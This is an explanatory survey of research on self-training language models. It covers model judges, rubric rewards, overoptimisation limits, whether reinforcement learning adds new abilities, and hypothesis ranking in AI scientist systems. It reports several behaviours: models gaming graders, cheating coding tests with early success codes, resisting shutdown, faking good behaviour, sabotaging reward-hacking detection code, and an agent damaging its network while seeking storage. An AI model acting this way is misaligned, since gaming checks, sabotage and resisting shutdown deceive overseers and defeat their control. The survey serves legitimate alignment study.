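Voting works only when a program can compare the answers, and two good essays on the same question rarely match. The same is true of medical advice, summaries and other answers that can't be verified. People can judge them, but experts' time is expensive, and Yang and colleagues add that human feedback may become less informative as models approach human ability. Developers therefore have a model grade each answer, using either a separate model or the one that wrote it.

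### From a constitution to self-rewarding models

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human labels for harmlessness with a model's judgement. A model answered a prompt, criticised its answer using a written principle and rewrote it, and the rewritten answers became training data. A model then chose the better of two answers by such principles. Its choices trained a reward model, which supplied the score for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers rated the resulting model at least as highly as one trained on human judgements of harm. People still wrote the principles, and the starting model had learned to be helpful from human feedback.

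That reward model stayed fixed once training began. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, let the judge change along with the model. They fine-tuned Llama 2, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, on 3,200 human-written responses and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. Then they ran this loop:

1. A fixed model writes new prompts that resemble the human ones.
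2. The model in training writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each response out of 5, three times, and the system averages the grades. The instructions award points for qualities such as relevance and clarity.
4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses form a pair, unless their scores are equal.
5. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the winner of each pair more probable relative to the loser, without a separate reward model.
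6. The updated model writes and grades the next round's responses.

GPT-4, as an outside judge, preferred the model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo in 9.9% of cases before the loop, 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. The model also became a slightly better judge, ranking pairs of responses the way people had in 78.7% of cases at first and 81.7% at the end.

However, the average answer more than doubled in length, and judges tend to give longer answers better marks. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the gain, although their blind comparison of answers to 50 prompts favoured the later models. Mathematics and logical reasoning barely improved. We also can't learn much from two rounds about where such a loop leads.

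### Scoring criteria as rewards

By 2025 many developers had replaced the single overall grade with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer to a particular question should meet. When every criterion describes something desirable, the reward is

R = Σ w_k g_k / Σ w_k

where w_k is the weight of criterion k, and g_k is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for naming the likely cause, 3 for explaining when to seek urgent care and 2 for mentioning a common side effect. An answer that does the first and last of these earns 0.7. If it also gives a dangerously wrong dose, it still earns 0.7, because no criterion covers the dose.

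*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a model with 7 billion weights, trained on medical questions with a fairly accurate judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. They chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but the original model's on 78.4% when not given it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

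About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for including certain content, and less than 9% went to checking whether it was true or penalising faults. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it might mislead. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, since the team didn't train a model on rebalanced rubrics.

### A judge that is usually right

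Even a complete rubric would need a judge that applied it correctly. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct, 70% are plainly wrong and 10% are wrong but persuasive. The judge accepts 90% of the correct answers, 10% of the plainly wrong ones and 95% of the persuasive ones. In each round, the model trains on the accepted answers and learns to reproduce them in the same proportions. After n rounds, the three shares are proportional to 0.2 × 0.9ⁿ, 0.7 × 0.1ⁿ and 0.1 × 0.95ⁿ.

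| Rounds of selection | Correct | Plainly wrong | Persuasive but wrong | Share the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 70% | 10% | 34.5% |
| 1 | 52% | 20% | 28% | 75.1% |
| 3 | 63% | 0.3% | 37% | 91.6% |
| 13 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 92.5% |
| 50 | 12% | 0% | 88% | 94.4% |

All the improvement comes from removing plainly wrong answers. Once these are gone, each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer against a persuasive wrong one by the ratio of their acceptance rates, 0.90/0.95 ≈ 0.947. Thirteen rounds turn odds of 2 to 1 into roughly even odds. Accuracy eventually approaches zero, while the overall acceptance rate climbs towards 95%.

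The judge never changes, but its verdicts become less reliable. It judges 81.5% of the original answers correctly but only 47% of the answers after round 13, because the loop has removed the cases that were easy for it to judge. Testing a judge on a model's original answers can therefore overestimate how accurate it will be later.

If the two acceptance rates were reversed, with the judge accepting 95% of correct answers and 90% of persuasive wrong ones, accuracy would rise towards 100% by the same arithmetic. In the long run, the kind of answer the judge accepts at the highest rate becomes the most common, even if it is very rare at the start.

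### Where persuasive errors come from

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as

J = r_true + B + ε

where r_true is the answer's real quality, B is the judge's bias towards features such as length or flattery, and ε is random noise. A model can learn to exploit only the bias. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) characterises human feedback as noisy with little bias, and AI feedback as the opposite.

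One well-documented bias is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that models which were better at recognising their own writing also favoured it more. The same year, Wataoka and colleagues found that when a judge model assigned a text high probability, it marked the text higher than people did, whoever had written it. A judge with this bias will reward a model of the same kind for writing what that model already tends to write, much as sharpening does. Epoch AI, a research group, found in November 2026 that models preferred their own output to better human work.

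Judges can also score a response highly because it states that it is correct. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes such responses and reports regrading them with a judge instructed to ignore these claims and quote supporting text.

A judge from a different company may still share the writer's mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

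Mahmoud and colleagues measured how a model learns to exploit a judge's mistakes. Every 25 training steps, they identified the criteria that the training judge newly marked as met, and calculated the share, by weight, that all three reference models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, a cheap judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but both judges made the same kinds in similar proportions. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

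Scores can also rise without any training. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, had a model write a solution, criticise it and revise it over many rounds. With an untrained model as the critic, the scores kept rising while accuracy stayed flat.

### When the judge changes too

In Yuan and colleagues' loop, the model used the same weights to write and judge answers, and it improved at both. Sharing weights can also make a model worse at both. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked self-reward fidelity, which measures how closely a model's grades for its current answers match those of an outside judge (here GPT-5). When the grades are just accept or reject, fidelity is the share of answers on which the two agree.

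Llama-3.1-8B, trained on safety questions, started with a fidelity of 84.8%. Over three rounds, the average score GPT-5 gave its answers rose from 89.9% to 92.2%. The team then repeated the experiment with some of the model's correct verdicts reversed. With initial fidelity reduced to 80.6%, the score rose by only 0.3 points, and with it reduced to 72.1%, the score fell by 13.3 points. The range of fidelity in which scores start to fall differs between models and tasks, so 80% is not a safe threshold in general.

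Zhu and colleagues repeated the runs with a frozen copy of the original model as judge, to find out how much of the damage came from the judge getting worse. The first update was identical in both versions. After that, at 72.1% initial fidelity, the score fell by a further 12.8 points with the changing judge and by 0.1 points with the frozen one. The score kept falling with the changing judge because its bad verdicts altered the weights that produced its next verdicts.

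A self-rewarding loop can fail this way without tampering. Under the same training, the smaller Llama-3.2-3B fell from 88.6% to 45.4% in three rounds, and its fidelity dropped from 71.8% to 44.4%.

### How hard a judge can be pushed

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true score changes as optimisation against an imperfect judge continues. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion weights stood in for people. It labelled pairs of answers, and the team used those labels to train smaller reward models, which served as imperfect judges. The amount of optimisation is d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. When the system picks the highest-scoring of n answers, the true score follows

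R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the judge. A higher α means a faster initial gain, and a higher β means an earlier decline.

For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the first formula peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, with a true score of 1.25. Choosing the best of n answers gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about 1,400 answers. Beyond that point, adding more answers raises the winner's score from the judge but lowers its true score. Gao and colleagues worked out the first formula from runs with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

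The decline requires something like the persuasive errors in the worked example, because random noise doesn't explain it. If the judge's score were the true score plus independent noise with the same variance, and both were normally distributed, a two-point rise in the judge's score would bring an average rise of one point in the true score, however far the optimisation went. Larger judges and more training data gave better true scores. A KL penalty only stopped the process earlier and didn't improve the true score at a given distance from the original model.

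DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added a limit that depends on M, the number of comparisons available for training the judge. They proved that, in a simplified model, the gain in true score is at most

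σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true scores among possible answers, K is the allowed KL divergence and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit. More data raises it very slowly. If p = 1 and K is large, doubling the limit set by 1,000 comparisons would take about 8 trillion. In experiments where a model with 70 billion weights supplied the preferences, a curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The theorem assumes that developers choose the comparisons in advance, so it doesn't cover those who keep collecting new comparisons on the model's latest answers.

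### Does reward hacking spread to other behaviour?

A model that learns to game its grader may also behave worse elsewhere. In 2025, Taylor, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on about a thousand harmless examples of gaming a grader, in short tasks such as writing poems and simple functions. The models then gamed graders on new kinds of task. One of them, GPT-4.1, also wrote fantasies about becoming a dictator in unrelated conversations, and it tried to avoid being shut down.

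Later that year, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, gave a pre-trained model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, such as ending the program with a success code before the tests could fail. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training runs that they knew allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at the same time it began to misbehave more in other ways, such as cooperating with malicious users and faking good behaviour. When asked to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

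Standard safety training made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent. Preventing the cheating worked, as did more varied safety training and a line in the training prompt that described cheating as acceptable in that exercise. That line reduced misbehaviour other than cheating by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated almost every time. The team attributes the reduction to the model no longer associating cheating with bad behaviour in general.

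These experiments show that reward hacking can spread, but not how often it would in ordinary training, because the researchers deliberately taught the models to cheat. The reinforcement learning experiment also used tests rather than a model's judgement for grading.

### Stopping early and freezing the judge

The simplest protection is to stop training before the true score falls, which requires a warning sign. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge from another model family. A widening gap is a useful warning because a constant bias in either judge can't cause it. But the gap won't reveal a weakness that both judges share. The paper's remedy is to leave out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the rubric varies during training.

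Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They measured how much more probable the model's rubric-guided answers were with the rubric than without it. With the cheap judge, this difference stopped shrinking at about the time real quality peaked, while the training reward kept rising.

Freezing the judge prevents the feedback that Zhu and colleagues observed, but the judge keeps its original errors, as in the worked example. A frozen judge can still help, as Bailey and colleagues' guide did in self-play. But when Zhu and colleagues trained a Qwen model mainly on questions where its own verdicts were unreliable, its score fell from 86.6% to 79.4% with a frozen judge. With their own method, which weakens the part of each update that would change the model's verdicts on 16 sample answers, the score fell to 81.7%.

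### Asking the judge different questions

In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) improved models without reference solutions or another model's help. The model writes eight solutions to each question and checks each one in three ways. It guesses the question from the solution and compares its guess with the original, looks for factual and logical errors, and judges whether the answer is correct. It repeats each check five times and keeps only solutions that pass every time. Training on these raised a Qwen model with 4 billion weights from 59.3% to 69.3% on AIME 2026 and from 39.3% to 46.0% on HMMT, both American maths contests. In coding, training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse.

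Repeating one check does little to catch persuasive errors. In the worked example, if the judge voted five times independently and approved an answer only when all five votes agreed, it would accept 59% of correct answers (0.9⁵) and 77% of persuasive wrong ones (0.95⁵). One round with this stricter judge has the same effect as five rounds with the original. A different kind of check is more likely to catch what the first one missed. In Lee and Liang's experiment, the three checks together added 8.4 points on average, compared with 4.9 for asking five times whether the solution was correct. They trained for only one round and used problems with known answers to choose which version of the model to keep, so the result doesn't show that the loop could run unsupervised for long.

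### Teaching the judge with reference solutions

Wu and Raghunathan's self-trained verification relies on mistakes being easier to find with a correct solution to compare against. They show a model a problem, a flawed attempt and the reference solution, and it writes a criticism of the attempt. A copy of the model then learns to criticise the attempt in the same way without seeing the reference. The copy also earns a reward for correctly judging whether the attempt's final answer is right.

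The test used science problems that Qwen3-8B had failed in every earlier attempt. The model scored 1.5% without any checking and 21.0% when it could revise its answers for up to 20 rounds using the trained verifier's criticism. The same revision process with an untrained verifier reached only 2.1%, so nearly all the gain came from training the verifier. A model about 30 times larger scored 8.0% without a verifier.

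The verifier's criticism also helped train a model that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. The model's first-attempt accuracy on hard mathematics problems rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with the verifier's criticism, and to 29.8% when the model criticised itself without verifier training. In both cases the reward depended on whether the final answer matched the known one. Bad criticism could therefore mislead the model but not earn it a reward, which makes it safer to use a model's judgement as advice than as the reward.

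Some developers add a check on the judge's own grading. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes a version of Yuan and colleagues' method in which the model also grades its own grading, but this adds no outside information. DeepSeek did add outside information when it trained DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes and checks proofs in ordinary language. A verifier rewarded only for its overall verdict can score a bad proof correctly while reporting a fault that isn't there. Wu and Raghunathan explain that DeepSeek therefore used human assessments of the verifier's criticism to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported faults are real. When they tried the idea with GPT-5.2 as the meta-verifier, it had little effect. They could not obtain DeepSeek's own meta-verifier, so their result is weak evidence about how well that one works.

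### Replacing the judge with consequences

The self-trained verifier gets all its outside information from problems that people have already solved. A loop working on new problems needs evidence from another source. In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) trained a model without a judge. The model wrote code that ran in an artificial computer network, and they kept an attempt as training data only if it gained the model storage space. In separate tests, the average gain per run rose from about 5,200 megabytes to 18,100 after one round of training and 25,600 after twelve.

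Because the code either frees storage space or doesn't, a model can't succeed by persuading a judge. Dodgson and colleagues argue that this makes it impossible to optimise a proxy, but storage space is still a proxy for anything else people might want. In its search for space, the model sometimes damaged the network so badly that the system had to build a new one.

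## Does self-training add new abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

A model that scores higher after self-training may be solving problems it couldn't solve before, or it may be more reliably solving problems it used to get right occasionally. If only reliability improves, anyone with a good verifier could get the same answers by sampling the original model more often. The theory of sharpening predicts that only reliability improves when a model trains on its own scores, but training with an outside verifier might also add new abilities.

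### When the original model overtakes the trained one

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), allowing hundreds of attempts per problem. It tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights and Llama-3.1-8B on six mathematics benchmarks, and ran similar tests on coding and on problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as attempts increased. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the original 32-billion-weight model solved about 9% more of the problems when each model had 128 attempts. In a separate run, the share of training questions solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

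An example with two problems, A and B, shows how training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. The original model solves A in 30% of attempts and B in 2%. Training raises A to 90% and lowers B to 0.1%, so average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, and its average pass@256 is 99.7%. The trained model still almost certainly solves A but has only a 23% chance of solving B, so its average pass@256 is 61%. B's success rate can fall because most groups of eight attempts at it contain no success to reinforce, while training on A keeps changing the same weights.

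Lucky guesses don't explain the crossover. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. They found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of the original model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. By contrast, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored higher than the original at every k. Yue and colleagues concluded that distillation can teach a model new ways of reasoning, while the RLVR methods of the time only made existing ones more likely.

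Small tests can't settle the question. *What Broke & Why* (2026) treats a similar crossover as decisive, but its test had only 30 problems. Reinforcement learning lowered a 14-billion-weight model's pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, which means the original model solved 20 problems and the trained one solved 19.

### What the gains consist of

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from, on physics and mathematics. Yang divided each change in pass@1 into three parts:

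- Finishing: answering before the token limit more often.
- Reliability: being right more often when the model does finish.
- Reach: solving problems that the original model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the same quantity with the two models swapped.

The subtraction matters because a model can fail eight times by chance on a problem it sometimes solves. If it has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, it fails all eight 43% of the time.

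Solving problems that the original model could not solve never added more than 2.1 points. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model solved, 3.5% still counted as new after Yang resampled or read the solutions. Under tight token limits, most of the change came from finishing answers before the limit. On one set of problems where training had helped at a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% at that limit and the originals 44%. With about 64,000 tokens, the originals reached 80%. All 20 trained models started from reasoning models whose abilities distillation had already broadened, so reinforcement learning may have had less to add.

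*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong by default before training and right afterwards. The original model solved each of the 29 within 64 attempts. Longer training did improve reasoning modestly, but it improved formatting much more.

A trained model's advantage over the original can come from a small fraction of its tokens. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ran an original and a trained model side by side, used the trained model's preferred token at the roughly 4% of positions where the two models' preferences differed, and sampled the rest from the original. On 120 AIME problems, this hybrid scored 18.4%, compared with 10.0% for the original and 19.3% for the trained model. Making the original begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, was enough on its own to raise its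 score to 13.2%.

With 256 attempts, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%, so a model can become more accurate without losing as much variety. Zhang and colleagues also tried a sampler that favours responses the original model already finds probable. It did not consistently improve results on AIME, which suggests that reinforcement learning does more than make probable responses more probable. But the sampler produced more repetitive text, so it may have been a poor test of sharpening.

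### Whether more training extends reach

Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the set of problems a model can solve. Yang's comparison included ProRL v2, a model from this line of work, and found that its gain in physics came mostly from finishing answers within the token limit. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a model with a trillion weights, reports both new abilities and greater reliability in one run. Pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. The early rise could mean the model learned to solve new problems, though learning to finish and format answers might also have contributed.

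Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, go a long way towards resolving the dispute. They trained small models from scratch on 9 million computer-generated games, so they knew how often the training data showed each behaviour. In one game, a key normally opens a chest 80% of the time. If the lock has changed, the key never works and the player needs a hammer. For a lock that changes 5% of the time, two failures with the key raise the probability of a changed lock to

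0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2²) ≈ 57%

and switching to the hammer becomes the better choice.

The team varied how often the games showed this switch, then applied reinforcement learning. When players switched in 1 of 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to do it. At 1 in 232 or rarer, none of 90 runs did, and training made the switch even rarer. With four to eight times as much training, however, 15 of 20 runs learned the 1-in-232 switch, so the original model did not set a fixed limit at that rate.

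The outcome depended on how many groups of attempts were likely to include a success. If each attempt has a probability q of switching and winning, then M groups of N attempts should contain

M × (1 − (1 − q)^N)

successful groups. About 10 gave a run one chance in ten of learning the switch, 35 gave even odds, and 80 gave nine chances in ten. For example, if q is 0.0001, then 6,400 groups of 16 attempts should include about 10 successful groups. Four times as many groups should include about 41, which makes learning slightly more likely than not.

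Success on some problems also carried over to others. In most runs, the model learned to switch tools for all nine tested rules or for none. In one run, it learned to switch for a rule on which it had never tried the alternative tool during training. A model can therefore learn to solve a problem it never solved in training if it succeeds often enough on related ones. Bailey and colleagues intended their practice theorems to help in this way. The threshold of 35 came from tiny models in an artificial world, and it changed with the training method and model size.

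Changing the reward can also protect rare successes. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that training for pass@k shifts effort from problems the model solves reliably to those it rarely solves. If the model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, a small increase in that rate raises pass@16 by about 12 times that amount, but the same increase has almost no effect on a problem it already solves half the time.

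### Internal-only training on logic puzzles

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, tested how closely training on a model's own verdicts can match training on true answers. They used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which. If A says "B and I are both knaves", A must be a knave, because a knight couldn't say it. Since the statement is false, B must be a knight. A program can check the solutions, and adding people makes the puzzles harder.

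The models came from Google's Gemma 3 family. In the basic method, a model wrote eight answers to each puzzle and judged each answer 16 times. DPO then trained it to prefer answers it had mostly accepted over ones it had mostly rejected. In the revision method, the model criticised and rewrote its answers over several turns, and training favoured a corrected answer over the version before it. Most training used puzzles with two or three people, and the test puzzles had two to eight.

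| Training | Accuracy, 4 billion weights | Accuracy, 12 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 47.5% |
| Own verdicts, one round | 40.7% | 51.1% |
| Own verdicts, with criticism and revision | 42.2% | 52.8% |
| Own verdicts, three rounds | 44.1% | – |
| Own verdicts, easy puzzles then harder ones | 44.8% | – |
| True answers, one round | 46.6% | 53.6% |
| True answers, easy puzzles then harder ones | 53.3% | – |

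With revision, the larger model's accuracy came within a point of what training on true answers achieved. Qi and colleagues attribute this to its greater ability to judge and correct its own work, and their measurements on smaller models fit this explanation. Given 50 correct answers, the model with 4 billion weights recognised 26 as correct, and one with 1 billion weights recognised 16. In one step of revision, the 4-billion-weight model corrected 27 of 100 answers and made 12 correct ones wrong. The smallest model made about as many answers wrong as it corrected, and training with revision left its accuracy at 7.8%.

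The larger model also had less to gain. Training with true answers added only 6.1 points to its accuracy, and revision added 5.3, or 87% as much. For the 4-billion-weight model, one round with true answers added 15.6 points, and revision added 11.2, or 72% as much. The comparison may also favour revision, because the runs with true answers apparently didn't include corrected answers.

The 4-billion-weight model's pass@1 rose by 13 points over three rounds of training on its own verdicts, but its pass@32 hardly changed, from 78.0% to 78.8%. It became more reliable on puzzles it could already solve. Gains were smaller in other settings. Qwen2.5-7B's score on the puzzles rose from 17.3% to 19.4%, whereas training on true answers raised it to 30.6%. When Gemma trained on more open-ended questions, its MATH-500 score rose by less than two points.

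### An untrained model that appears to learn

Counting the problems a model solves only after training can be misleading, because the model may have solved some of them by chance. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B twice on 60 AIME problems, with 128 attempts per problem and no training between tests. The model failed every attempt at 25 problems in the first test, then solved 7 of them in the second, each on just one attempt.

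If a model rarely solves a problem, the problem can look newly learned after training even when the model's success rate hasn't changed. A model that solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts has a 53% chance of failing every time in 128 attempts and a 47% chance of succeeding at least once. If training leaves that rate unchanged, the problem will still look newly learned in about a quarter of comparisons between 128 attempts before training and 128 after.

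Requiring two correct answers removed all seven false gains but was still unreliable. When the team compared 11 separate evaluations of the untrained model with one another, making 110 comparisons, the stricter rule still counted 5.8% of unsolved problems as learned. Xu and colleagues instead pooled all 11 evaluations, for 1,408 attempts per problem, and used a statistical test to find problems whose success rate had risen. When they held out each untrained evaluation in turn and treated it as the result of training, the test found no gains.

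They also documented other shortcuts that produced false conclusions:

| Shortcut | What happened |
|---|---|
| Judging each problem by one default answer | An untrained model seemed to lose 9 of 200 problems and gain 6, mostly because of how the server batched requests |
| Ignoring changes in answer length | The most effective training looked the most destructive, because the model wrote longer answers and ran out of tokens |
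| Testing too few problems | A pilot with 112 problems was too small to detect a difference between two methods |
| Training only once | The same method lost between 0.55 and 1.53 problems for each one gained, depending on the run |
| Testing safety with ten prompts | Refusals of harmful requests seemed to fall by 10 points, an effect that disappeared with 50 prompts |

### Rarely solved and never solved problems

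In a better-controlled experiment, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds of 256 problems and varied the source of the solutions. One version of the model trained on its own solutions that agreed with its majority vote. Another, based on STaR, trained on its own solutions that reached the known answer. For comparison, a third trained on solutions from gpt-oss-120b, a stronger OpenAI model.

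The untrained model had solved 22 of the AIME problems at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Distillation, which trains on the stronger model's solutions, improved results on 8 to 11 of these problems in each run, while self-training with STaR improved results on 0 to 2. Both methods used the same answer key to select solutions, so stricter marking can't explain the difference. Distillation also raised overall accuracy far more, by 13 to 16 points, but its advantage on the rarely solved problems was larger than that gain would predict.

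The results are less informative about problems the model had never solved, which made up only ten of the 22. Distillation improved five of these in at least one run and self-training improved two, a difference that could easily be chance. Self-training can reinforce occasional successes on a rarely solved problem, but on a never-solved one the model must first find a success or transfer something it learned elsewhere. If the trained model could solve one of these problems in, say, 1% of attempts, the test would probably have missed it.

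Xu and colleagues used one model family, adjusted a small set of added weights and made only about 270 updates, so they claim only that this particular kind of training didn't give the model new abilities. Longer training might do better because, by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' reasoning, such a short run gives rare successes few chances to appear.

### Abilities lost through self-training

Self-training also made the model worse at many problems it had been solving. Xu and colleagues selected 1,163 mathematics problems that were moderately difficult for the model. They counted a problem as lost if the model's success rate fell from at least half to below roughly 41%. The model lost 106 problems with STaR and 88 with majority voting. An untrained model tested equally often typically lost 8. Over half of the losses after self-training were larger than any change in success rate that the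 untrained model showed.

Average accuracy rose by 5.6 points in the same STaR run, so these losses don't show in the overall score. But a "lost" problem is one the model became less reliable at solving, and it could often still solve it with repeated attempts. The team also chose problems on which changes would be easy to see, so the losses of 8% to 9% don't estimate how much a model forgets in general.

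The target score itself can collapse, even with an exact verifier. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on programming problems, rewarding code that passed the tests. Pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. That was a single run, but average pass@1 also fell in 20-step runs repeated from several random starting points, from a peak of 34% to 17%. With GRPO, it fell from a peak of 37% to 20%.

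KL penalties didn't prevent the collapse, but saving the best version helped, at least in the short term. After another 20 steps of training, the version from step 50 scored 81%, while the one from step 150 scored zero. Unlike the collapse of voting rewards, this failure is visible in the training score, so developers can watch for it and stop training.

Lin also argues, on weak evidence, that training damages other abilities while the target score rises. The comparison on C++ problems doesn't include the untrained 7-billion-weight model, so it can't show a loss. On non-English prompts, every model scored about zero, including an untrained one with 32 billion weights. Xu and colleagues' STaR run is better evidence that losses can occur while a score rises.

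### What would show that an ability is new

Repeated failures don't prove that a model can't solve a problem. After n straight failures, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n, or 2.3% after 128 attempts and 0.2% after 1,408. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million attempts at each problem. Yue and colleagues point out that even random tokens would include a correct solution after astronomically many attempts. A claim that an ability is new therefore has to include a number of attempts.

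Suppose a model solves a problem in 0 of 1,408 attempts before training and 64 of 128 afterwards, and the same thing happens in several separate training runs. Its success rate has risen from below about 0.2% to about 50%. For anyone limited to 100 attempts, this is close to a new ability, because the original model would probably have had less than a 20% chance of solving the problem, while the trained model would almost certainly solve it.

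To rule out other explanations for a gain, researchers should use test problems that are in neither the pre-training data nor the self-training set. AIME 2026 meets the first condition for Qwen3-8B, whose training data ends in March 2025. The original model should have enough tokens to finish and a prompt that gets it to present its answers properly. A person or a proof checker should check the solutions, because a final answer can be right by luck. Distillation from a stronger model is a useful comparison, because a test that can't detect gains from distillation probably has too few problems or attempts.

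A failed training run may show only that the model needed more attempts. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues estimate that a switch ten times rarer than the 1-in-232 one would need about 40 times their original training budget for a 50% chance of success.

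## How do AI scientists come up with hypotheses and choose among them?

A new hypothesis has no known answer to check it against, and testing it in a laboratory can take months. An AI scientist can write far more hypotheses than anyone could test, so it has to choose a few before it has any experimental results. It usually relies on a model to judge them, and model judges have the same weaknesses here as when they are used in training.

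### Searching, combining and criticising

*From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a catalytic reaction that slows over time. To explain it, an AI scientist could search the literature for known causes and look for patterns in the data, such as a greater slowdown at higher concentrations. It could then combine these findings into the hypothesis that molecules gradually block the sites where the reaction takes place. A critic, usually another copy of the model, would look for facts that the hypothesis can't explain, and the system would revise it.

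Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, point out limits to these steps. Literature searches miss most failed experiments, because researchers rarely publish them. A critic that only ranks ideas can't add any that the model never wrote.

### One hypothesis in Google's Co-Scientist

Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a system of several agents that all use Google's Gemini 2.0 models. In one test, they asked it for drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, but that nobody had yet tried against it, even in the laboratory. One of its proposals was KIRA6, a compound that blocks a protein called IRE1α. Proposals go through these steps:

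1. A generation agent searches the web, summarises papers and writes hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate between experts.
2. A reflection agent reviews each hypothesis, first from the model's own knowledge and then with a literature search. It can also split a hypothesis into separate assumptions and check each one. Its review of KIRA6 found that researchers had already studied IRE1α in this leukaemia, but not with this compound, and rated the idea moderately novel.
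3. A proximity agent groups similar hypotheses so that the system can remove duplicates.
4. A ranking agent runs a tournament in which a model simulates a scientific debate between two hypotheses and picks a winner.
5. An evolution agent rewrites the leading hypotheses by combining them, simplifying them or adding support from the literature.
6. A meta-review agent looks for criticisms that keep coming up and adds them to the other agents' prompts for the next round.

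The model's weights never change, so anything the system learns during a run stays in its prompts and memory.

Experts reviewed the resulting list and sent the top three candidates to the laboratory, where only KIRA6 had much effect. It was 18 times as potent against one line of leukaemia cells as against non-leukaemic control cells, but two other leukaemia lines were less sensitive to it than the control cells.

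### How the tournament keeps score

Co-Scientist rates its hypotheses with the Elo system, which chess players also use. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected share of wins for A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

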